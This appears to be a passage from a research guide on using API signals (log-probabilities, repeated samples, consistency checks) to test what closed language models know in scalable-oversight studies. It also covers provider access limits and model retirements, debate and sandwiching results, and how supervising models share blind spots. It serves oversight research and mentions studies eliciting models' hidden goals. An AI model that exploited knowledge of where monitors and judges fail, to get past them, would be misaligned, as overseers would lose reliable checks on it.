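| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 26 | Yes | Implied, with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | No | Probably not |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17 | No | Probably not |

Only the entry for GPT-6 Astra rests on a direct statement. OpenAI's *Changelog* said when the model was released that it supports neither log-probabilities nor custom values of temperature and top_p. Most of the other entries rest on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities whenever the reasoning effort is not "none". This implies that the three models that accept "none" will return log-probabilities at that setting, and that GPT-6.1 Sol never will. The GPT-6.2 entries are inferences from OpenAI's reasoning guide, which says that both models reject "none". Given the faults on the GPT-5 models, a researcher should send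 GPT-6 Luna a few test requests before designing a study around its log-probabilities.

The option to turn off reasoning can disappear quickly. GPT-6 Sol, released on September 22, can run without reasoning, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, released a week later, can't. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6.2 Sol as the company's model for everyday work and GPT-6.2 Astra as its new frontier model. Both became available in the API on the same day (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). An oversight study of either GPT-6.2 model would probably have to do without log-probabilities.

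The new Decisions API, which became generally available on October 22, also uses GPT-6 Luna. It returns answers of a fixed type and accepts up to 400 questions about the same input in one request. That might suit Sam and colleagues' follow-up questions, but it is unconfirmed whether the API returns a probability with each answer.

### What the newest models still return

Repeated sampling works on every model that returns text. OpenAI's chat endpoint can return up to 128 answers per request where the model supports it, so a thousand samples would take eight requests. But a researcher who can't set the temperature can't request the greedy answer, which *Inside-Out* used as its baseline. They also can't raise the temperature to get more varied answers, as Cywiński and colleagues did when looking for secrets.

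Hidden reasoning makes sampling more expensive. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, and a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them for one problem. A study that draws 20 answers to each of 500 questions from GPT-6.2 Astra, at $40 per million output tokens, would cost $400 in output if each answer took 1,000 tokens, mostly hidden, and $8,000 if each took 20,000. With GPT-6 Luna, at $0.50 per million, the output would cost $5 or $100.

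OpenAI's API reports how many reasoning tokens each answer used. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks, so the count might give a rough idea of how hard a question was for the model. Like other measures of difficulty, it wouldn't show whether the model had the answer stored.

OpenAI's API returns a model's raw reasoning only in encrypted form, which customers can send back to continue a conversation but can't read. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, offers summaries of the reasoning on some models but warns that not every request will produce one. It also warns that trying to extract the raw reasoning in other ways may breach its acceptable use policy and get an account limited or suspended. Some elicitation experiments come close to such extraction. For example, a researcher who tries dozens of prompts to make a model reveal what it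 considered before answering "democratic" should get permission first.

OpenAI still sells embeddings, but through separate models. As of August 2026, its catalog, *Models*, lists three text embedding models, and GPT-6 Astra does not support the embeddings endpoint. The embeddings therefore come from a different model than the one that generates the answers.

### Closing dates

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in three steps. Since May 7, 2026, organizations that had never used the service have been unable to start training jobs. On July 2, OpenAI also excluded organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose access to training on January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base models.

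On January 14, 2027, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, the models that oversight researchers have used most, along with every fine-tuned version of them. A researcher who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on January 6 would have eight days to test the result.

OpenAI announced these shutdowns on October 14, 2026, three months ahead. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, and three months for specialized variants. It gave the full six months for GPT-5 and o3, which shut down on December 11, 2026. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got shorter notice. For some models, customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date by arrangement with OpenAI's sales team.

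GPT-5.1, one of the reasoning models that returned log-probabilities, will be withdrawn on April 1, 2027. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Luna seems to keep log-probabilities. Even if OpenAI allowed fine-tuning on Luna, only customers with an active fine-tuning account could do it, and only through January 6.

### Stated and inferred reasons

OpenAI has said little about why it made these changes. It presents the retirement of old models as a routine result of launching safer and more capable ones. When a developer requests log-probabilities from a reasoning model, the error message says only that such models don't support them. In an email that a customer quotes in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, the company announces that it is winding down the service and gives dates but no reason.

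One explanation observers have offered for these restrictions is that log-probabilities help outsiders extract information about a model. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues showed how to recover part of a model's weights. Nazir and colleagues have also used log-probabilities to reconstruct prompts that a provider might want to keep secret. A related explanation is distillation, training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. A list of 20 probabilities gives the imitating model more information than a single chosen token, and a written chain of reasoning probably gives it more still.

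These explanations don't fit all of the facts. If OpenAI withheld log-probabilities only to prevent copying, it would have little reason to return 20 of them per token from GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. When it withholds log-probabilities, it also withholds control of temperature and top_p, though that does little to prevent copying. OpenAI may want its reasoning models to run with the sampling settings it chose, or it may consider log-probabilities less useful once a hidden chain of thought has largely settled the answer, but both explanations are guesses.

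Engineering work and expense could matter as well. The user who described the masking of unlikely tokens believes that OpenAI runs a second, parallel calculation to produce the log-probabilities it shows, so that customers don't see its special tokens. If that is true, every new model needs extra work before it can return log-probabilities. The customer who quoted the email suggests that OpenAI is cutting fine-tuning to save money. OpenAI first cut off organizations that had never used the service, which is consistent with low demand, but a company closing a popular service might do the same to protect its existing customers.

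Access has increased before. GPT-4 did not expose probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues tested it, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 later did. The reason a provider withdrew a signal helps predict whether it will return. If demand was low, requests from researchers might persuade the provider to restore it. If the provider feared copying, it is more likely to offer the signal under an agreement that limits who can use it and how.

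### Access by special arrangement

OpenAI already gives approved organizations models that the public can't use. GPT-6 Rosalind is for life sciences research, and GPT-6 Cyber is for finding and testing software vulnerabilities. Both programs select customers by purpose and offer specialized ability. OpenAI's announcements mention neither log-probabilities nor activations, but the programs show that the company can vet organizations and manage separate levels of access.

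Other possible routes are the providers' programs for outside researchers, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which provides for independent evaluators. It is unconfirmed whether any of them gives outsiders log-probabilities, raw reasoning or activations from a current closed model. When applying, it is worth asking about each of these kinds of data separately, since permission to test a model before its release may still only allow sending prompts and reading text.

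An oversight study could benefit from much less than access to the weights. The most useful small concession would be for providers to return the probability that a current model assigns to an answer the researcher supplies. A researcher could then see how probable "authoritarian" was when the model wrote "democratic". A provider could go further by running a researcher's probe on its own servers and returning one score per answer, a limited form of what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. These scores would reveal far less about the model than its activations would, but the provider would have to limit the number of requests and check what each probe measures.

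Without such an agreement, the simplest way to get internal access is to study another model. OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and says the larger can run on a single high-end graphics processor. A researcher can probe both, but the results would not show what GPT-6.2 Astra has learned.

### What researchers can no longer repeat

The retirement dates affect many of the closed-model results on which the case for API signals rests:

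| Study | What it tested | Closed model | Announced shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Stated and borrowed confidence | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | October 23, 2026 |
| Sam and colleagues | Follow-up questions | GPT-3.5 | October 23, 2026 |
| Sam and colleagues | Follow-up questions | GPT-4o mini | January 14, 2027 |
| Calderon and colleagues | Stored facts that a model fails to recall | GPT-5 | December 11, 2026 |
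| Goldshtein and colleagues | Error detection from lists of log-probabilities | GPT-4.1 | January 14, 2027 |
| Binder and colleagues | Self-prediction after fine-tuning | GPT-4o | January 14, 2027 |
| Li and colleagues | Admission of hidden goals after fine-tuning | GPT-4.1 | January 14, 2027 |

The dates are for the last version of each model, and some earlier versions were shut down sooner. For example, OpenAI shut down the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024.

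How much this matters depends on the method. Calderon and colleagues' experiment needs only text, so anyone can repeat it on a newer model. Goldshtein and colleagues' method needs log-probabilities, which GPT-6 Luna can probably supply. The fine-tuning studies are the hardest to repeat. Binder and colleagues' key control was a second model trained on the first model's behavior, and after January 6 nobody will be able to train one from an OpenAI model through the public service. A researcher could repeat the experiment with two open-weight models, but could no longer check the original result for GPT-4o.

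Researchers can still run some analyses on saved data after a model is withdrawn. GURI, Goldshtein and colleagues' detector, still needs to be compared with a classifier that uses only the answers' text. That comparison will remain possible if someone has kept GPT-4.1's answers and lists of alternatives, but researchers won't be able to test the detector on the model's answers to new questions. Those who plan to publish results from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 therefore have until mid-January to collect more samples than they currently need.

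Exact replication is difficult even while a model is available. OpenAI used to let customers set a seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable, but it never guaranteed identical results and has now deprecated the setting. Some models have fixed, dated versions, such as the GPT-5.5 version of April 23, 2026. GPT-6 Astra's documentation lists only one, undated version, so researchers have no earlier copy to return to if the model's behavior changes.

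A model can change while its name stays the same. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the two models processed images and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Text-only studies were probably unaffected. OpenAI also uses the name "chat-latest" for whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and regularly replaces that model. A study of "chat-latest" comes closest to what the public sees, but may be impossible to repeat a month later.

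To get log-probabilities from a current OpenAI model, researchers have to switch off its reasoning, which changes what they measure. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many facts a model can't recall directly, so a study of GPT-6 Luna without reasoning might count many facts as inaccessible that users easily get with reasoning on. The study could also count facts as accessible that those users don't get, if reasoning leads the model to abandon a correct first answer.

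Asking a model to show its working may reduce the gap. OpenAI advises developers who use GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off to prompt it to think or outline its steps before answering. The working then appears in the output, where a researcher can read it and request the log-probability of each token, which *PiCSAR* requires for the reasoning chain. The researcher would still have to compare these answers with those from the normal reasoning mode, because a model may reason differently in text that the user will see.

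## Using the signals in an oversight experiment

Oversight experiments have used token probabilities and repeated samples since at least 2022, mostly to choose among a model's answers or arguments, or to measure a judge's confidence. Researchers have seldom used these signals to find out whether a model knew the correct answer to a question it got wrong.

### Sandwiching and debate

Bowman and colleagues read token probabilities from the supervised model, which Anthropic had trained. They measured the model's accuracy without human help by taking the answer letter with the highest probability, which gave the 57% baseline on MMLU. Showing the model five solved questions beforehand raised its score to 62%. When it also made 20 attempts at written reasoning and a second model picked the best one, it reached 66%. The baseline therefore probably understates how many of the answers the model had,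 although reasoning can also produce an answer that a model never learned.

The participants saw only text. They reset the conversation twice per question on average. They also found it helpful to ask about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, which could expose inconsistencies. This is an informal version of sampling consistency.

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a less informed judge picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. With two options per question, the best model judge was right 76% of the time after a debate and 54% of the time after a "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

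The log-probabilities in this study came from GPT-4-Turbo, not from the debaters. In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo compared up to 16 versions of each argument, and the debater used the version with the highest rating for persuasiveness. This also worked for debaters built on Claude, because GPT-4-Turbo needed only their text. But the scores measure how persuasive an argument is to a reader, so they don't directly measure the debater's knowledge.

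Khan and colleagues also converted GPT-4-Turbo's log-probabilities for "A" and "B" into a confidence score for its verdicts. The judge was overconfident. They report that in 25% of cases it stayed more than 98% confident even though swapping the order of the answers reversed its decision. They expected GPT-4's base version, which had no chat training, to be better calibrated, but it always chose "A". Repeated sampling was more useful. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised accuracy after debates by 4 percentage points but slightly lowered it after consultancies. A one-sided argument probably misleads the judge the same way each time, and voting can't correct that.

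Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024) worked at Google DeepMind but had no log-probabilities from their debater, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Instead, they asked the model to read four versions of each argument and choose the most persuasive. They also preferred this method because it compared the candidates with each other, while the earlier method compared each one with a dummy argument. Using a single version instead of the best of four hardly changed the judges' accuracy, so the missing log-probabilities may have made little difference to their results.

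Kenton and colleagues also studied models arguing for the answer they believe. They treated the model's direct answer to each question as its belief, and this answer was right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges noticed wrong answers much more often in a debate than in a consultancy. But a direct answer is a crude measure of belief, and repeated samples or P(True) might have shown that the model knew some of the answers it got wrong.

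A third possible explanation for a wrong verdict in a debate is that a model stated the right answer and the judge ignored it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic-problem debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. Researchers should therefore check whether the answer is already in the transcript before looking for latent knowledge.

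### Contradictions as evidence of error

When nobody can check a model's answers directly, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for sets of answers that can't all be right. They use questions related in a way that constrains their true answers. If the model's answers violate that constraint, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must, to be consistent, give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

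The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts and used only the text of the replies. The model reasoned before stating a number, and the researchers took the median of several runs. They scored each violation from 0 to 1. For instance, if a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, the violation is 0.3. The table shows how often violations exceeded 0.2. The last column gives the results when the researchers told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together.

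| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Records and running totals move only one way | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The researchers asked identical questions four times and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations on the rewording check. The last column shows that a model can improve on one check without becoming more consistent in general. If a developer trains a model to pass known checks, those checks might therefore become less informative.

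Internal access can make such checks more effective. In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues tested a small legal model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact in the case rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact that the model's final attention layer weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. An outsider could reword every fact in turn, but would need many more requests.

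In the Lewin example, the assistant said in the second conversation that the democratic group was the most productive, but in the third it ranked "participative" leadership higher. Both statements can't be true unless the two words mean the same style. A participant who noticed this would have had reason to distrust the assistant without knowing anything about the experiment. The contradiction wouldn't have shown the participant the right answer, and a model that is guessing contradicts itself as easily as one that knows the fact but fails to recall it.

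Contradictions can also indicate how reliable a model is overall. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and Sudhir, 2024) measures inconsistency by how much a trader could earn from it. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out at most $1. This measure correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores, which average the squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. Passing every check is weak evidence of accuracy, since a model's forecasts can be consistent with one another and still be wrong.

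### When the supervisor makes the same mistakes

Many oversight experiments use one model to supervise another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how similar two models' mistakes are, using the probabilities that both assign to the options of multiple-choice questions. Their observed agreement is the chance that answers drawn from the two models would match:

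c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) · p₂(option)

They then subtract the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, c_exp, and rescale:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) has a maximum of 1 and is 0 for models that agree only as much as chance would predict. If a model doesn't supply probabilities, Goel and colleagues assign 1 to the option it chose and 0 to the others. This can badly distort the observed agreement on individual questions. Two models that split their probability 49–51 and 51–49 have an observed agreement of 0.50, but the substitute gives 0. For models at 99–1 and 51–49, the observed agreement is 0.51, but the substitute gives 1. Drawing one random answer from each model would be a better substitute, because the share of matches over many questions approaches the true observed agreement,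 c_obs, if the sampling settings leave the probabilities unchanged.

Goel and colleagues had nine open-weight models judge the free-form answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between score and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Across 130 models, the more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes were.

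Llama 2's confidence helped predict GPT-4's errors because the two models found the same questions hard. That similarity is a drawback when the substitute model has to judge whether a particular answer is right, since it may share the misconception behind a wrong answer.

Similarity also matters when a stronger model is trained on a weaker supervisor's answers. Earlier work had attributed the stronger model's improvement to its latent knowledge. Goel and colleagues estimated that knowledge by fine-tuning the stronger model on correct answers. Of the questions that this fine-tuned version got right and the weak supervisor got wrong, the model trained by the supervisor answered 71.9% correctly. The supervisor can't have taught it those answers. But it also answered correctly 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the fine-tuned version got wrong. A researcher who fine-tunes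 a model on non-experts' answers therefore can't attribute the whole improvement to latent knowledge.

### Estimating how many errors involved known answers

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a closed model's errors concern facts it had learned, and uses a proxy that flags an answer when, say, P(True) for the reference answer is above a cutoff. All the numbers in this example are invented. The model gives 1,000 wrong answers and knew the right one in 200 cases. The proxy catches 70% of these 200 and wrongly flags 20% of the other 800:

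- 0.70 × 200 = 140 correct flags
- 0.20 × 800 = 160 false flags

Only 140 of the 300 flags, or 47%, are right. A flag on the Lewin answer would raise the chance that the model knew the fact from 20% to 47%, which doesn't settle the matter. Reporting that the model knew 30% of the answers would also be wrong. But if the researcher knows the proxy's two error rates, the true share can be worked out. Let θ be the share of errors with a known answer, d the detection rate and f the false-flag rate. The flagged share p is then

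p = d·θ + f·(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (d − f) = (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.20

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction for models that grade other models' answers, and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The correction works for any yes-or-no test.

The correction magnifies chance variation because it divides by d − f. With 1,000 errors and exactly known rates, the 95% interval for θ would run from about 14% to 26%. If the rates were estimated from 100 known and 400 unknown answers, the interval would widen to about 11% to 29%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that includes both sources of error and a way to choose the labeled examples to narrow it.

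A small study can't get a useful estimate this way. Bowman and colleagues' four participants gave about 400 assisted answers on MMLU, of which roughly 98 were wrong. With the proxy above, the interval for those errors would run from 2% to 38%. The best achievable score would be between about 76% and 85%, so the researchers still couldn't say whether 75% was close to the maximum.

Weak proxies make this worse. If d were 35% and f were 25%, one extra flag per hundred answers would raise the estimate by 10 points. The correction can even produce an impossible rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a model that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalog. For one catalog, the false-flag rate or its counterpart was estimated from only three labeled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

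### Whether the error rates carry over

To measure d and f, the researcher needs to know which errors involved known answers, but for a closed model that is what the researcher is trying to find out. The rates therefore have to come from an open-weight model, where a probe can supply the labels. Any mistakes the probe makes will affect the rates, and the rates may not apply to the closed model. The next table shows what happens if the researcher assumes rates of 70% and 20% but the closed model's real rates differ. The true share is 20% in every row, and the numbers are again invented.

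| Real detection rate | Real false-flag rate | Answers flagged | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 300 | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 260 | 12% |
| 70% | 15% | 260 | 12% |
| 70% | 30% | 380 | 36% |
| 50% | 15% | 220 | 4% |

If the proxy catches only 50% of the known answers, the estimate falls to 12%. A 5-point drop in the false-flag rate has the same effect, because there are four times as many unknown answers as known ones. Both changes produce 260 flags, so the researcher can't tell which rate has changed.

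*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the term "judge-invariance assumption" for the requirement that a grader's error rates stay the same across graded models. It also describes calibrating on answers from the model under study, but that requires labels that a closed model can't supply. The assumption looks doubtful for latent knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, P(True) came much closer to the probe on Llama than on Gemma, although the models were of similar size and answered the same kinds of questions.

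A researcher can partly test whether d and f carry over from open-weight models to a closed one. One test is to measure both rates on several open-weight models, treat each model in turn as if it were closed, estimate its share using the other models' rates, and compare the estimate with the result from its own probe. If the estimates are far off, the rates probably won't suit a closed model either. The calibration should use the same exam questions as the experiment, because GURI, the detector that reads token identities, lost more accuracy when the dataset changed than when the model did.

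Two further checks use the closed model itself. To estimate the false-flag rate, the researcher can ask about events after the model's training data end, or about invented people with made-up reference answers. The model can't know these answers, so every flag is false. To estimate the detection rate, the researcher can find facts that the model states correctly in every fresh conversation, then use misleading prompts to make it get them wrong, as Simhi and colleagues did. However, a model may treat an invented name differently from a real fact it never learned. Facts it can normally recall are also probably easier to detect than one it never states, like "Volvo Buses", so the second check probably overstates the detection rate.

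If the rates vary between open-weight models, the researcher can calculate θ with each pair and report the lowest and highest results, since a single figure would not show this uncertainty.

### Choosing a signal

Which signal to use depends on the question and on whether the person asking it has the answer key. In an oversight experiment, the researcher has the key but the participants don't.

| Question | Suitable signal | Main weakness |
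|---|---|---|
| Which answers should a non-expert distrust? | Repeated samples, or confidence borrowed from an open-weight model | Misses errors that both models make, or that one model repeats |
| Must at least one answer be wrong? | Contradictions between related questions | Doesn't show which one |
| Was the right option a close second? | Log-probabilities of the option letters | Hard to interpret after hidden reasoning |
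| Could the model have given the right answer if asked again? | Samples in several wordings, graded with the key | Can't rule out rare answers |
| Does the model recognize an answer it didn't give? | P(True) for the reference answer and for plausible wrong ones | Favors popular misconceptions |
| Did the conversation talk the model out of its answer? | Samples from fresh conversations | Needs an answer the model normally gives |
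| Does the model hold facts that no prompt brings out? | Fine-tuning on unrelated questions, with controls | May teach as well as elicit |
| Do the supervisor and the model share blind spots? | CAPA from option probabilities or samples | Needs multiple-choice questions |

Embeddings don't answer any of these questions.

For the Lewin answer, the cheapest first step would be to ask the question many times in fresh conversations. If "authoritarian" appeared regularly, the conversation or the wording had probably caused the assistant's mistake. If it never appeared, the next step would be to measure P(True) for all the options. Fine-tuning would be worth its cost only for a large set of such questions.

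### What to report

Every study should give the exact model version, the reasoning setting, the number of samples per question and the dates of the requests.

Other details affect the result almost as much:

- the exact prompts, and the temperature and top_p values or the fact that the provider fixed them
- how many alternative tokens the API returned, and what the researchers did when a token was missing from the list
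- whether the requests went directly to the provider or through a relay
- the baseline behind any claim about the share recovered
- for a corrected estimate, the uncorrected share as well, along with the open-weight model that supplied the error rates and the number of labeled answers behind each rate

Researchers should also save the full responses, including the lists of alternative tokens, so that others can later apply a different pair of error rates.
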